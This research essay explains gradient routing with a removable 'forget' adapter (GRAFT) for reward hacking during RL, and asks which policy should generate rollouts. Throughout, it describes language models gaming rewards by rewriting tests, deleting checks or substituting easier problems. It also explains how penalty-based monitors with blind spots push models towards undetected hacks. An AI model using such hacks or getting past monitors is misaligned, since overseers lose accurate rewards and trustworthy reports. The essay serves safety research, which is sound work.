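# Which policy should generate rollouts when training with a removable misbehaviour module

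## Removable modules, rollouts and the two policies to choose between

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its attempts at a task and updating its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scoring rule has a loophole, the update strengthens attempts that use the loophole as readily as honest ones. Some recent methods accept that the model will learn to use loopholes and try to steer that learning into a removable module, a separate set of parameters that the developer deletes before releasing the model. Throughout training, the developer can run the model with the module on or off. Either version can generate the attempts used for training, and it is not obvious which should.

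*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment built around one such loophole. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. For example, given 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, the model can add all three numbers. The prompt contains two Python files, one with the problem and a blank for the expression, and the other with a test that checks the answer. The model can edit both files, and it earns reward when the test passes.

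An honest attempt fills in the blank. But the model can also rewrite the test so that it always passes, or change the numbers in the problem file until the sum is easy. Khalifa and colleagues call the test result the proxy reward and correctness on the original problem the true reward. They define a reward hack as an attempt that earns the proxy reward without the true reward. More broadly, a reward hack is any behaviour that earns high reward against the developer's intent. The environment is useful for research because the true reward is exact and easy to compute. The experimenters withhold it from training and use it only to count hacks afterwards. A developer with a real, messier task usually cannot count hacks this way.

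### Learning from scored rollouts

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from a model during training and then scored. In the example above, it is the model's written reasoning and the two files it returns. The model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one, so repeated attempts at the same prompt differ. Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs.

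The update follows from a formula known as the policy gradient, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, derives in full. Written for whole rollouts, it reads:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\tau$ is a rollout, and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability the policy gives that rollout. Moving the parameters along the gradient of the log-probability makes the rollout more likely. The advantage $A(\tau)$ is how much better the rollout scored than a baseline. A positive advantage raises the rollout's probability, and a negative one lowers it.

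The policy $\pi_\theta$ appears twice in this formula. Under the expectation sign, it is the rollout policy, which generates the rollouts. Inside the logarithm, it is the updated policy, which supplies the probabilities that the update will change. In ordinary training, both are the same model to within a few update steps, so they don't need separate names. With a removable module, they can differ.

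Data are on-policy when the rollouts come from the policy being updated, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, such as an older version of the model, a different model or a fixed dataset. On-policy training takes a lot of compute because every round needs new rollouts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts it with direct preference optimisation, which trains on a fixed set of human or machine preferences and generates no rollouts during training. This takes much less compute, but the data become less representative of the model's outputs as the model moves away from whatever produced them.

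Most experiments relevant to removable modules use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of rollouts, scores them, and compares each with the rest of the group. It estimates the baseline from the group's scores instead of using a critic, a second model that is typically as large as the one being trained (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). If the model makes sixteen attempts at an arithmetic problem and four pass, those four get positive advantages and the other twelve get negative ones. If all sixteen pass or all fail, the advantages are all zero and provide no training signal.

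In GRPO, the rollout policy determines which behaviours appear in training, and only those can be reinforced. It also sets the standard each attempt is compared with, so an honest solution stands out in a group of failures but not in a group of successful hacks.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes GRPO and its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), as essentially on-policy methods that can tolerate a small mismatch between the two policies by reweighting the rollouts. The reweighting normally corrects for a slight lag, for instance when a developer takes several update steps on one batch of rollouts. A model with a large module removed may differ from the full model by much more than that.

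### Monitors and the hacks they miss

Developers who suspect reward hacking can add a monitor, a classifier that checks each rollout and flags suspected hacks. The monitor may be a list of keywords or another language model. Either will miss some hacks, and the misses tend to follow a pattern.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately build this pattern into their experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their monitor for the arithmetic environment flags every rollout that replaces the test with one that trivially passes, and nothing else. It misses rollouts that keep the test but delete the check that the expression uses each number exactly once, and rollouts that substitute an easier problem.

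Subtracting a penalty from the reward of every flagged rollout, which is the natural way to use a monitor, can train a model towards misbehaviour the monitor misses. In a toy task from the same paper, a small model answers questions such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns 1.0, and a loophole in the reward adds 0.1 for a filler word like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flags "actually" but not "indeed". Before any penalty, "a banana is actually yellow" and "a banana is indeed yellow" both earn 1.1. A penalty of 2 on flagged answers lowers the "actually" version to −0.9, while the plain answer still earns 1.0 and the "indeed" version still earns 1.1. Training that follows the reward will therefore move towards the "indeed" version.

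Under the penalty, hacks that the monitor misses earn the most reward. Discarding flagged rollouts instead leaves the same problem, because the answer with "indeed" still earns more reward than the plain one among the rollouts that remain. The developer, who sees only that the flags have stopped, may well conclude that the hacking has stopped too. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* starts from the same concern, that training against a monitor could lead to evasive behaviour.

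Evasion is not inevitable, because training can strengthen the unflagged hack only if it appears in some rollout and receives more reward than honest work. Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties do produce evasion, and they do not measure how often that happens in practice.

### Gradient routing and the removable module

The alternative is to leave the reward alone and use the monitor's flags to decide which parameters each rollout updates. This uses gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), two years before it was used on reward hacking in large models.

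A neural network learns in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired output. The backward pass computes how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss. Gradient routing multiplies these adjustments by a mask that depends on the type of data. A mask value of 1 lets a part of the network learn from an example, and 0 prevents it. The masks apply only to the backward pass, so every part of the network still contributes to the output in the forward pass, including the parts that will learn nothing from the example.

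Cloud and colleagues turned this into a procedure for removing a capability, in three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons to the network.
2. Route: during training, send the updates from unwanted data to the new neurons, and reduce or block them elsewhere.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons.

In one of their tests, the unwanted data were children's stories that mention forests or trees. They also tried routing in a small reinforcement learning problem, a five-by-five grid with two kinds of goal square. The policy had a module for each kind. The supervisor could tell which kind of square the agent had reached only in some episodes. In those episodes the update went to the matching module, and in the rest the whole network learned as usual.

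The case for routing rests on the labels being incomplete, since with complete labels it would be simpler to delete the unwanted data. Cloud and colleagues propose an effect they call absorption: once labelled examples have built a useful feature in the new neurons, that feature also contributes to the model's predictions on similar unlabelled examples. This reduces the errors on those examples, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same thing. For reward hacking, the hope is that features built from hacks the monitor catches will also absorb hacks it misses.

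Later work has applied routing to larger models. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes GRAM, a method that aims to achieve in one training run what would otherwise take several models, each trained on differently filtered data. Training on a fixed dataset like this doesn't require choosing which policy generates the data, but reinforcement learning requires that choice at every step because the model being trained generates its own training examples.

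Ward and colleagues brought routing to reinforcement learning on language models with a method they call GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning. They freeze the original model and add two small sets of new neurons, called adapters, to the feed-forward network in each of its layers. If $x$ is the input to one of these networks, the output becomes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)$$

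where $\mathrm{MLP}$ is the original network. The term $g_R$ is the retain adapter, which the developer keeps at deployment. The term $g_F$ is the forget adapter, which is meant to hold the unwanted behaviour and which the developer deletes. In an eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, the two together come to 56.6 million parameters, about 0.7% of the original. Flagged rollouts change only the forget adapter, and unflagged ones change both.

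An undetected hack counts as unflagged, so its update reaches the retain adapter, and whatever the adapter learns from it remains after the removable module is deleted. The choice of policies affects both how many undetected hacks appear in the rollouts and how strongly each one changes the retain adapter.

The full model has both adapters on. The ablated model has the forget adapter off, and is the version users eventually get. At the start of training the two behave identically, because the adapters' output weights begin at zero. Their behaviour diverges as the forget adapter learns. The blog post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* uses a pair of adapters similar to GRAFT's, called the deployed and quarantine adapters, but tries to separate hacks from honest solutions through the adapters' starting values instead of a monitor's flags.

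### Two choices, four combinations

A finished rollout is a fixed string of text with a score attached. Either version of the model can compute its own probability for each token in that string and then learn from it. The rollout policy and the updated policy can therefore be chosen separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Update computed through the full model | Update computed through the ablated model |
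|---|---|---|
| **Rollouts from the full model** | GRAFT's main training steps | Nearest case: anchor samples in the supervised version of GRAFT |
| **Rollouts from the ablated model** | Recontextualization, with a prompt in place of the adapter | GRAFT's anchor updates |

The updated policy, whose probabilities enter the loss, is distinct from the set of parameters that change. When GRAFT processes a flagged rollout, the loss uses the full model's probabilities, but the mask lets only the forget adapter change. One could also compute the loss through the full model and update only the retain adapter. That would still differ from an update through the ablated model, because the forget adapter would contribute to the probabilities and the retain adapter would learn on top of that contribution. In an update through the ablated model, the forget adapter is not part of the calculation and cannot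 learn.

A single training run can use more than one combination, as GRAFT does. Its main steps sample from the full model and update through the full model. It also runs anchor updates, in which the ablated model both generates the rollouts and supplies the probabilities, because the main steps never directly train the outputs of the ablated model, which is the one users will get. In the Qwen3-8B experiments, each round has 1,024 rollouts from the full model and 64 from the ablated model, the latter on a separate set of programming problems. Without the main steps, GRAFT would be plain GRPO on the ablated model.

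The other two combinations are off-policy by construction. Generating fresh rollouts would fix ordinary staleness but not this gap, because it comes from the forget adapter. The gap should widen as the adapter learns the behaviour it is meant to hold.

Recontextualization is the closest existing method to generating rollouts from the ablated model and updating through the full model, but it uses a prompt instead of an adapter. It resembles inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the bad behaviour, then drops the instruction at deployment. The theory is that the instruction reduces the pressure on the model to learn to misbehave unasked. The instruction is removable, like the forget adapter. As Ward and colleagues describe it, recontextualization leaves the instruction out while the model generates its rollouts and adds it only for the update.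 The analogy is close but not exact, since a prompt has fixed wording while a forget adapter keeps learning throughout training.

If the full model generated the rollouts and the update went through the ablated model, the deployed version would train directly on attempts made with the hacking module switched on. GRAFT has no reinforcement learning step like this. The closest is its supervised experiment, which trains the model to imitate a fixed set of coding transcripts from other companies' models and passes a random 1% of the unlabelled transcripts through the ablated model alone. In that experiment, the deployed version also learns from attempts it did not make, but the full model did not make them either.

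## Sampling from the full model

GRAFT's main training steps sample from the full model, so the forget adapter is switched on while the model searches for ways to earn reward. This has mostly worked in experiments so far, though it looks risky because an adapter that has learned to hack will produce more hacks to learn from. Ward and colleagues offer three explanations for why it has worked, only one of which depends on sampling from the full model.

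### One training step

On the target task, meaning the task with the loophole, each step of the algorithm in Ward and colleagues goes as follows:

1. The full model makes several attempts at each prompt in a batch (16 per prompt in the Qwen3-8B runs).
2. The environment scores every attempt with the flawed reward.
3. The monitor flags some of the rollouts. Their rewards stay the same.
4. GRAFT computes each rollout's advantage by comparing it with the other attempts at the same prompt, leaving flagged rollouts out of the average.
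5. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, at double strength.

Write $U$ for the unflagged rollouts, $F$ for the flagged ones, $N$ for the number of rollouts in the batch and $\ell(\tau)$ for the GRPO loss of one rollout under the full model. Leaving aside the anchor updates, the gradients for the retain adapter $\theta_R$ and the forget adapter $\theta_F$ are

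$$g_R = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\tau \in U} \nabla_{\theta_R}\ell(\tau) + 0 \cdot \sum_{\tau \in F} \nabla_{\theta_R}\ell(\tau)\right]$$

$$g_F = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\tau \in U} \nabla_{\theta_F}\ell(\tau) + 2 \cdot \sum_{\tau \in F} \nabla_{\theta_F}\ell(\tau)\right]$$

GRAFT can treat each rollout separately because, once it has fixed the advantages, the batch loss is a sum with one term per rollout.

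The factor of 2 makes up for the factor of 0, because an unflagged rollout updates two adapters of equal size and a flagged rollout updates only one. Without this correction, a flagged hack would shift the full model's behaviour about half as much as an undetected hack with the same reward. The full model would then learn undetected hacks faster, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty, which GRAFT is meant to avoid. The doubling assumes that the two adapters have the same number of parameters. Ward and colleagues expect unequal adapters to work too, but have not tried them.

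Adam, the usual optimizer, would partly undo both factors because it divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. If the monitor flags most rollouts, the retain adapter receives small gradients for many steps, and Adam scales them back up. A few undetected hacks could then move the retain adapter about as far as a full batch normally would. GRAFT keeps Adam but estimates the size of the gradients as if both factors were 1, so an adapter that receives less gradient because of the routing moves less.

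The rollout policy and the updated policy are the same model throughout these steps, for both flagged and unflagged rollouts. GRPO still computes importance weights, but they only correct for a short lag. In the Qwen3-8B runs, each batch of rollouts is used for four updates, so the full model being updated is at most three updates ahead of the one that generated the rollouts. In the smaller runs described below, each batch is used for a single update.

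### Results on Countdown-Code

The main experiment uses the arithmetic environment, where the editable test file gives models a loophole. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 1.2% happened to be hacks. After that, Qwen3-8B reached hack rates of 80–90% during reinforcement learning.

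Ward and colleagues reused this fine-tuning data so that their Qwen3-8B would explore hacks more consistently. The fine-tuned model, which they treat as the base model, hacked on 4.7% of rollouts before any reinforcement learning. On 2.0% of rollouts it replaced the test with one that trivially passes, which is the only hack the monitor flags. On 1.6% it removed the check on how often each number appears, and on 0.8% it substituted an easier problem. It hacked in other ways on a few rollouts.

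The experiments used eight random seeds for GRAFT and three for each alternative. They measured honest ability on a version of the task without the editable files, where hacking is impossible.

With no intervention, the model came to use trivial tests on most rollouts. Two of the three runs collapsed, and the average solve rate fell far below the base model's. A reward penalty on flagged rollouts eliminated the trivial tests, but the model instead learned to remove the number check on about 26% of rollouts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

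A developer could easily miss this. Ward and colleagues ranked the trained models by a score that a developer could compute, the rate of passing tests minus twice the rate of flagged hacks. Excluding GRAFT, the highest-scoring model was a penalised model that hacked on 28% of rollouts.

This monitor's blind spot is artificial, but penalties can also fail with more realistic monitors. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, most Qwen3-4B runs still ended in hacking when the penalty came from a language-model judge or from a classifier applied to the model's activations.

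GRAFT's full model also learned to hack, using trivial tests on up to 38% of rollouts. Switching off the forget adapter reduced the rate of all hacks to 1.6%. The ablated model solved 79.2% of problems, compared with 60.2% for the base model. This is a gain of 19 points, although Ward and colleagues report a gain of roughly 16 elsewhere in the paper. The hacks that the monitor misses never became common in the full model during training or in the ablated model afterwards.

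The ablated model therefore hacked less than the model it started from. Deleting the forget adapter alone can't explain this, because the frozen parameters still encode the hacking behaviour learned in fine-tuning. Some of the reduction must come from what the retain adapter learned.

The other comparisons help to show what routing contributes:

- **Two adapters without routing.** Both adapters learned from every rollout, and the experimenters still deleted one at the end. The solve rate matched GRAFT's, but the model hacked on roughly 22% of rollouts.
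- **Training only on the separate programming problems used for anchor updates.** This taught no hacking, but only slightly improved the arithmetic.
- **Inoculation prompting**, with the strongest of several prompts. This reduced hacking without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT.
- **Preventative steering**, which adds a vector associated with hacking to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. The outcome was similar to that of inoculation prompting.

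The comparison with inoculation prompting is less reliable than the rest, because Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT, the penalty and steering, but ran inoculation prompting at the rate they had chosen for training without intervention. I think the result without routing is the most informative, because it shows that having a second adapter to delete is not enough.

### Six toy environments

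Countdown-Code is a single task with a single blind spot, so Ward and colleagues varied both by training the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 in six toy environments. Only half the prompts in each environment have a loophole. The last column of the table gives the share of hacks before training and how much of that share the monitor would miss.

| Environment | Task | Hack | What the monitor misses | Hacks at start (missed) |
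|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat_extra | Repeat a phrase once | Repeat it several times | Repeats with other words in between | 0.3% (0.2%) |
| addition | Add two three-digit numbers | Add "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Answers that use only the last three words | 14.7% (2.8%) |
| sort | Sort a list of numbers | Copy the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other text between entries | 4.7% (3.3%) |
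| object_qa | Answer questions about objects | Same four words as in addition | Answers that use only "indeed" | 8.0% (6.4%) |
| cities_qa | Name a city's country | Same four words as in addition | Same as in addition | 3.7% (1.5%) |
| persona_qa | Answer questions about objects for a given persona | Add flattering words | Flattery without the word "beautiful" | 3.0% (2.0%) |

The banana question comes from object_qa, where only questions about colour have the loophole. An answer can collect the bonus for several filler words, up to 0.3 in total. An answer that contains both "indeed" and "actually" counts as flagged, so a hack goes undetected only if "indeed" appears without any of the other three words.

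Without intervention, the model often used both "indeed" and "actually", but with a penalty it settled on "indeed". GRAFT's full model learned to hack in all six environments, but did not shift towards the hacks that the monitor misses. The absence of a shift is expected if the monitor does not influence the reward. After the forget adapter was deleted, the hack rate was lower than with any alternative tested.

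These results have some caveats. The penalised models often did better on the honest task. In some runs, the ablated model's hack rate fell only after the full model's reward had levelled off, so a developer who stopped training at that point might deploy a model that still hacks. The anchor updates in these environments also penalise flagged rollouts, so the deployed version gets some direct pressure against hacking in addition to the routing.

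Ward and colleagues then varied the monitor's reliability, flagging each detectable hack with a probability of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. GRAFT led to less hacking than the penalty at every level, though often with a lower score on the honest task. Surprisingly, it often reduced hacking substantially even at 0.1, where nine out of ten detectable hacks update the retain adapter as if they were honest work, as do all the hacks in the blind spot.

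However, random misses are relatively easy for GRAFT to handle, because a random tenth of the detectable hacks still gives the forget adapter examples of every common form. A monitor that misses the most common hack altogether is a harder case.

Ward and colleagues created that case by swapping the detectable and undetectable hacks in three environments. In cities_qa and persona_qa, GRAFT still reduced hacking to around zero. The trained model hacked about 60% of the time. They attribute the two successes to a substantial fraction of the hacks remaining detectable after the swap.

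The starting rates don't explain the failure. The swapped monitor in the addition environment misses answers that use only "indeed", but so does the monitor in object_qa, where GRAFT worked even though about four-fifths of the initial hacks were undetectable. A more likely explanation is that Ward and colleagues tuned the environments so that training without intervention would converge on a high rate of the detectable hack. Swapping the categories in the addition environment probably meant that the monitor missed the hack that training favours. If so, GRAFT needs a monitor that catches a fair share of whatever the full model ends up doing, and a developer can't know that share in advance.

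### Preempted exploration

Ward and colleagues propose three explanations, each involving either fewer undetected hacks in the rollouts or a smaller effect of each hack on the retain adapter.

Preempted exploration means fewer undetected hacks appear, because the full model already has another way to earn the reward. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem too hard to solve honestly. One attempt removes the number check and passes, and the other 15 fail. Under standard GRPO, the one success has an advantage of nearly 4, which very strongly reinforces the hack. If 12 of the other attempts instead pass with trivial tests, the same hack is one of 13 successes, and its advantage is about 0.5. GRAFT weakens this effect by leaving flagged rollouts out of the average, but the advantage still falls to about 2.

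This explanation holds only if the full model does the sampling. If the ablated model generated the rollouts, removing the forget adapter would also remove most of the trivial tests from the group, so any undetected hack that still appeared would again stand out.

Countdown-Code provides fairly good evidence that the model could learn the undetected hack, and did so when the easier one was no longer rewarded. The base model removed the number check, which was the undetected hack, almost as often as it used trivial tests (1.6% against 2.0%). Under GRAFT, trivial tests became more common but removing the check didn't. When a penalty made trivial tests unrewarding, removing the check rose to about 26%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the penalty runs used a learning rate three times as high.

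Models trained on this task also tend to settle on one kind of hack. Khalifa and colleagues categorised the hacks of two trained models. The larger model rewrote the test file in almost every case, while the smaller one changed the target number to one it could reach and never edited the test file.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) provide independent evidence from a different setting. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with another language model judging the answers. Before that training, they fine-tuned the model to produce 14 kinds of worthless answer at varying rates, then measured how often each judge wrongly accepted each kind. They call the product of these two rates exposure, which is roughly how often each kind will earn reward at the start of training.

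In all 12 main runs where hacking took off, the kind with the highest exposure took off first. Nothing took off below a certain threshold of exposure. On hard problems, ten kinds of answer were above the threshold and still never took off. In nine of those cases, a kind with higher exposure took off in the same run instead. Preemption would produce this pattern, but kinds that were simply slower to take off would produce some of it too.

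But the first hack to spread did not always last. Four other runs each began with a model fine-tuned to produce only two of these kinds of answer. In three of them, the second kind took off 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. In each case, the judge accepted the later hack more often than the first. Lyu and colleagues explain that once one hack fills most of the group, the group's average reward approaches that hack's success rate, so only a more reliable kind of answer can still gain from the group comparison.

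For GRAFT, this means that preemption should hold only while the flagged hack earns at least as much reward as the undetected one. It does in Countdown-Code, because the flagged hack, a trivial test, passes whatever the model writes, while the undetected hack, removing the number check, still requires an expression that reaches the target. In a real task, the undetected hack might earn more, which would give the full model an incentive to switch to it.

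Preemption also can't explain all of GRAFT's results. In some of the toy environments, the full model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training, and the ablated model still did not learn them. The low-recall runs are further evidence of this, because the undetected hacks in those runs include the ones the full model has settled on.

### A supervised test, with no sampling

The clearest evidence that something else is involved comes from the supervised experiment in Ward and colleagues, which has no rollout policy. Half of the coding transcripts that Qwen3-32B learned to imitate contained reward hacking. The experimenters labelled a random 20% of the hacking transcripts, or 10% of the training data, and used them to update only the forget adapter. The remaining data was unlabelled, and almost all of it updated both adapters, although about 44% of it contained hacking.

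The experimenters tested the resulting models on 99 new tasks with exploitable grading. In one version of the test, the prompt told the model to look for ways to pass without doing the work. Under that prompt, the GRAFT model hacked on none of the tasks. The untrained model hacked on roughly 30%, as did a model trained on data with every hacking transcript removed. GRAFT solved about as many tasks honestly as that perfectly filtered model. A model trained with two adapters but no routing hacked on about 80% of tasks.

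Preempted exploration can't have played any part in this, because nothing the model did during training could change which transcripts it saw.

Without the prompt, the results are much less clear. With most methods, the model hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. This includes the version without routing, which also solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had a single training run. A random sample of labels is also easier to work with than a monitor with a systematic blind spot, because every kind of hack is likely to appear in the sample.

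GRAFT's hack rate of zero is also a little odd. If routing only stopped the retain adapter from learning hacks, the rate should fall no lower than 30%, the rate for the model that never saw any hacks. The forget adapter may also make hacking too likely on the honest transcripts, so that the retain adapter learns to counteract it. Removing the forget adapter would then leave that counteracting effect in place. The experiment does not test this explanation. Ward and colleagues point out that a developer may not want a model that refuses to hack when told to, since it is ignoring an instruction.

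### Inoculation

Under the inoculation explanation, each undetected hack produces a smaller update. The full model computes the loss with the forget adapter switched on. If what the adapter has learned from flagged hacks generalises to undetected ones, the full model already gives those a high probability, so there is little left to learn from them.

A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the model faces a single decision and takes the hack with probability $p$. Let $z$ be the score that the model gives the hack before converting scores to probabilities. Then

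$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

Reinforcing the hack once raises its score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the hack's probability. This factor is 0.99 when $p$ is 1% and 0.05 when $p$ is 95%.

This explanation requires the full model to be the updated policy but not the rollout policy, and it works without complications on a fixed dataset. When the full model also generates the rollouts, a more likely hack appears more often. If the hack earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the average push towards the hack per rollout is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the hack's probability. That is about 0.01 at a probability of 1%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.05 at 95%. A forget adapter that raises the probability of an undetected hack from 1% to 50% therefore makes the total push about 25 times stronger. The push soon fades as the probability approaches 100%, which protects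 the retain adapter. A forget adapter that only partly learns the undetected hack could strengthen the push on the retain adapter for a while.

Most of the evidence for inoculation comes from prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to data with an unwanted behaviour, such as code that passes only the visible test. They measured how strongly each prompt brought out the behaviour before training and how well training with that prompt kept the model from learning the behaviour. The correlation between the two was 0.57 for hacking in code, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a spurious pattern in restaurant reviews. This fits the idea that making a behaviour more likely in advance reduces how much the model learns it.

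One of their cases fits less well. A model without instruction training did not hack in response to any of the prompts, yet training with those prompts still reduced its hacking. The prompts may have raised the probability of hacking too little to show up in samples, or there may be another explanation.

In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe the effect as narrowing the gap between how much of a trait the model shows at first and how much the training data lead it to show. Both papers study only supervised training, where the problem of extra sampling does not arise.

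An adapter can do the same job as a prompt. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train one adapter on the unwanted behaviour alone, freeze it, and leave it attached while a second adapter learns the task. They then discard the first. Attaching the frozen adapter lowers the loss at the start of task training, as expected if it already accounts for part of the data. The method also works for behaviours that no prompt brings out, such as writing in a cipher the model does not yet know. This is useful for reward hacking, because a developer may not know which behaviour to request in a prompt.

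Ward and colleagues compared GRAFT with this method in the 32-billion-parameter experiment and report that GRAFT did better. They take this as a sign that inoculation by a fixed adapter doesn't fully explain GRAFT's effect. I would not put much weight on this, partly because there was only one run per method. GRAFT's forget adapter also trains on the unlabelled data, almost half of which is hacking, while the frozen adapter was trained only on the labelled transcripts. GRAFT's adapter may simply be better at inoculating.

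Inoculation also requires the forget adapter to learn something broader than the flagged hacks, and some evidence suggests that it does. Ward and colleagues tested the model trained on Countdown-Code on programming problems with a similar two-file layout. The full model hacked on 39.6% of them, against 11.5% for the base model and 9.9% for the ablated model. The full model's most common hack was hard-coding the answers to the visible tests, which is not possible in Countdown-Code. But it hacked only about as often as the base model on four of five other prompts that differed more from the training format.

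In Countdown-Code, inoculation probably did little. The full model generated the rollouts, so it would have produced undetected hacks often if it had given them a high probability, but it rarely produced them. When the full model does the sampling, undetected hacks should be rare if preemption is at work and common if inoculation is, so a developer who can count them could tell which is at work.

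### Absorption

The remaining explanation is absorption, which the original argument for gradient routing relied on. Here, the retain adapter would receive a smaller share of each update on an undetected hack because the forget adapter already has features for hacking.

Like inoculation, absorption requires the forget adapter to be on when the loss is computed, but it doesn't matter which model produced the text. Cloud and colleagues found that absorption disappeared when only one module per layer took part in each forward pass. The module for unwanted data could not help with unlabelled examples of the same kind, so the rest of the network learned them from scratch. An update through the ablated model would have the same problem.

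The best evidence for absorption comes from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained small language models from scratch on children's stories in English and Spanish, and routed the Spanish into a small set of parameters that they later deleted. Some of the Spanish had no label, so it could update the whole network. They then asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to be equally good at it.

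In one run, the model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of less than 1%. For the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish had no label. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the models tested ranged only from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

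With all masks off, they also measured the size of each story's gradient in each set of parameters, relative to the size of those parameters. Spanish stories mainly changed the parameters set aside for Spanish, and English stories mainly changed the rest. The separation was much weaker in the parameters meant for English, which received updates of similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size.

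It's unclear how far this carries over to GRAFT. Spanish and English share few words, while a hack and an honest solution to the same problem may be nearly identical except for one line. Labels were also missing at random from the Spanish data. When Ward and colleagues looked for a similar separation in their toy environments, the gradients did not divide strongly between the two adapters. They describe their evidence for absorption as weak and did not report these exploratory measurements in detail.

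One of their design choices does suggest that the split between adapters matters. They first tried LoRA, a common kind of adapter that adds a learned correction to an existing weight matrix, and found that it separated hacking from honest behaviour less well. Their explanation is that two such corrections simply add up. If the combined matrix is $W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$ and each correction is free to take any value, then

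$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_2}$$

for every example, where $L$ is the loss. An unflagged rollout would change both adapters identically, whatever the forget adapter had already learned, and absorption would be impossible. Real LoRA adapters are more constrained than this, so the problem should be milder. The adapters in GRAFT have their own hidden neurons, which means that an update can favour the one whose neurons already respond to the hack.

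## How the learning signal for honest behaviour is computed

The ablated model has to get better at the task as well as avoid hacks. When the full model generates the rollouts, honest attempts are scored against successful hacks in the same group. GRAFT changes the advantage formula to deal with this, but that can only help when a group contains enough honest attempts to compare with each other.

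### The advantage and GRAFT's baseline

For a rollout $\tau$ with reward $r_\tau$ in a group $G$, the standard GRPO advantage is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{r_\tau - \mathrm{mean}_{G}(r)}{\mathrm{std}_{G}(r) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the standard deviation puts groups with large and small differences in reward on the same scale. If $F$ is the set of flagged rollouts, the version in Ward and colleagues is

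$$A_{\text{GRAFT}}(\tau) = \frac{r_\tau - \mathrm{mean}_{G \setminus F}(r)}{\mathrm{std}_{G}(r) + \epsilon}$$

GRAFT changes only the mean in the standard formula. It compares the reward of every rollout, flagged or not, with the mean reward of the unflagged rollouts in its group. If the monitor flags the whole group, GRAFT uses the mean of all the rewards. Groups from anchor updates keep the standard formula.

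Without this change, blocking flagged rollouts from the retain adapter would not be enough, because their rewards would already have raised the mean. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for unreliable rewards in general, in which a suspicious rollout distorts the other rollouts' advantages and reducing its weight after normalisation does not correct them. STAR-GRPO reduces such a rollout's influence on both the centre and the scale of the group, whereas GRAFT removes a flagged rollout's influence only from the centre.

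Suppose the full model makes eight attempts at a problem. Five are flagged hacks that pass, one is an honest success, and two are honest failures. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. (Some implementations divide by $n-1$ when computing the standard deviation, which would make these advantages about 6% smaller.)

| Rollout | Reward | Standard advantage | GRAFT advantage | Adapters updated |
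|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success (one) | 1 | +0.58 | +1.54 | Both |
| Honest failure (each of two) | 0 | −1.73 | −0.77 | Both |
| Flagged hack (each of five) | 1 | +0.58 | +1.54 | Forget only, at double strength |
| **Total for the retain adapter** | | **−2.89** | **0** | |

The standard baseline pushes the retain adapter weakly towards the honest success and strongly away from each of the two failures. GRAFT's baseline is the mean reward of the unflagged rollouts, which is one third, so the total positive and negative pushes are equal.

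### Why the total should be zero

Ward and colleagues found that a negative total made the ablated model less stable. A short calculation suggests a further reason to avoid it. Treat the baseline as a fixed number $b$ and ignore the division by the standard deviation. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that the full model produces an unflagged rollout and $P(F)$ the probability that it produces a flagged one. The retain adapter learns only from unflagged rollouts, so the baseline contributes

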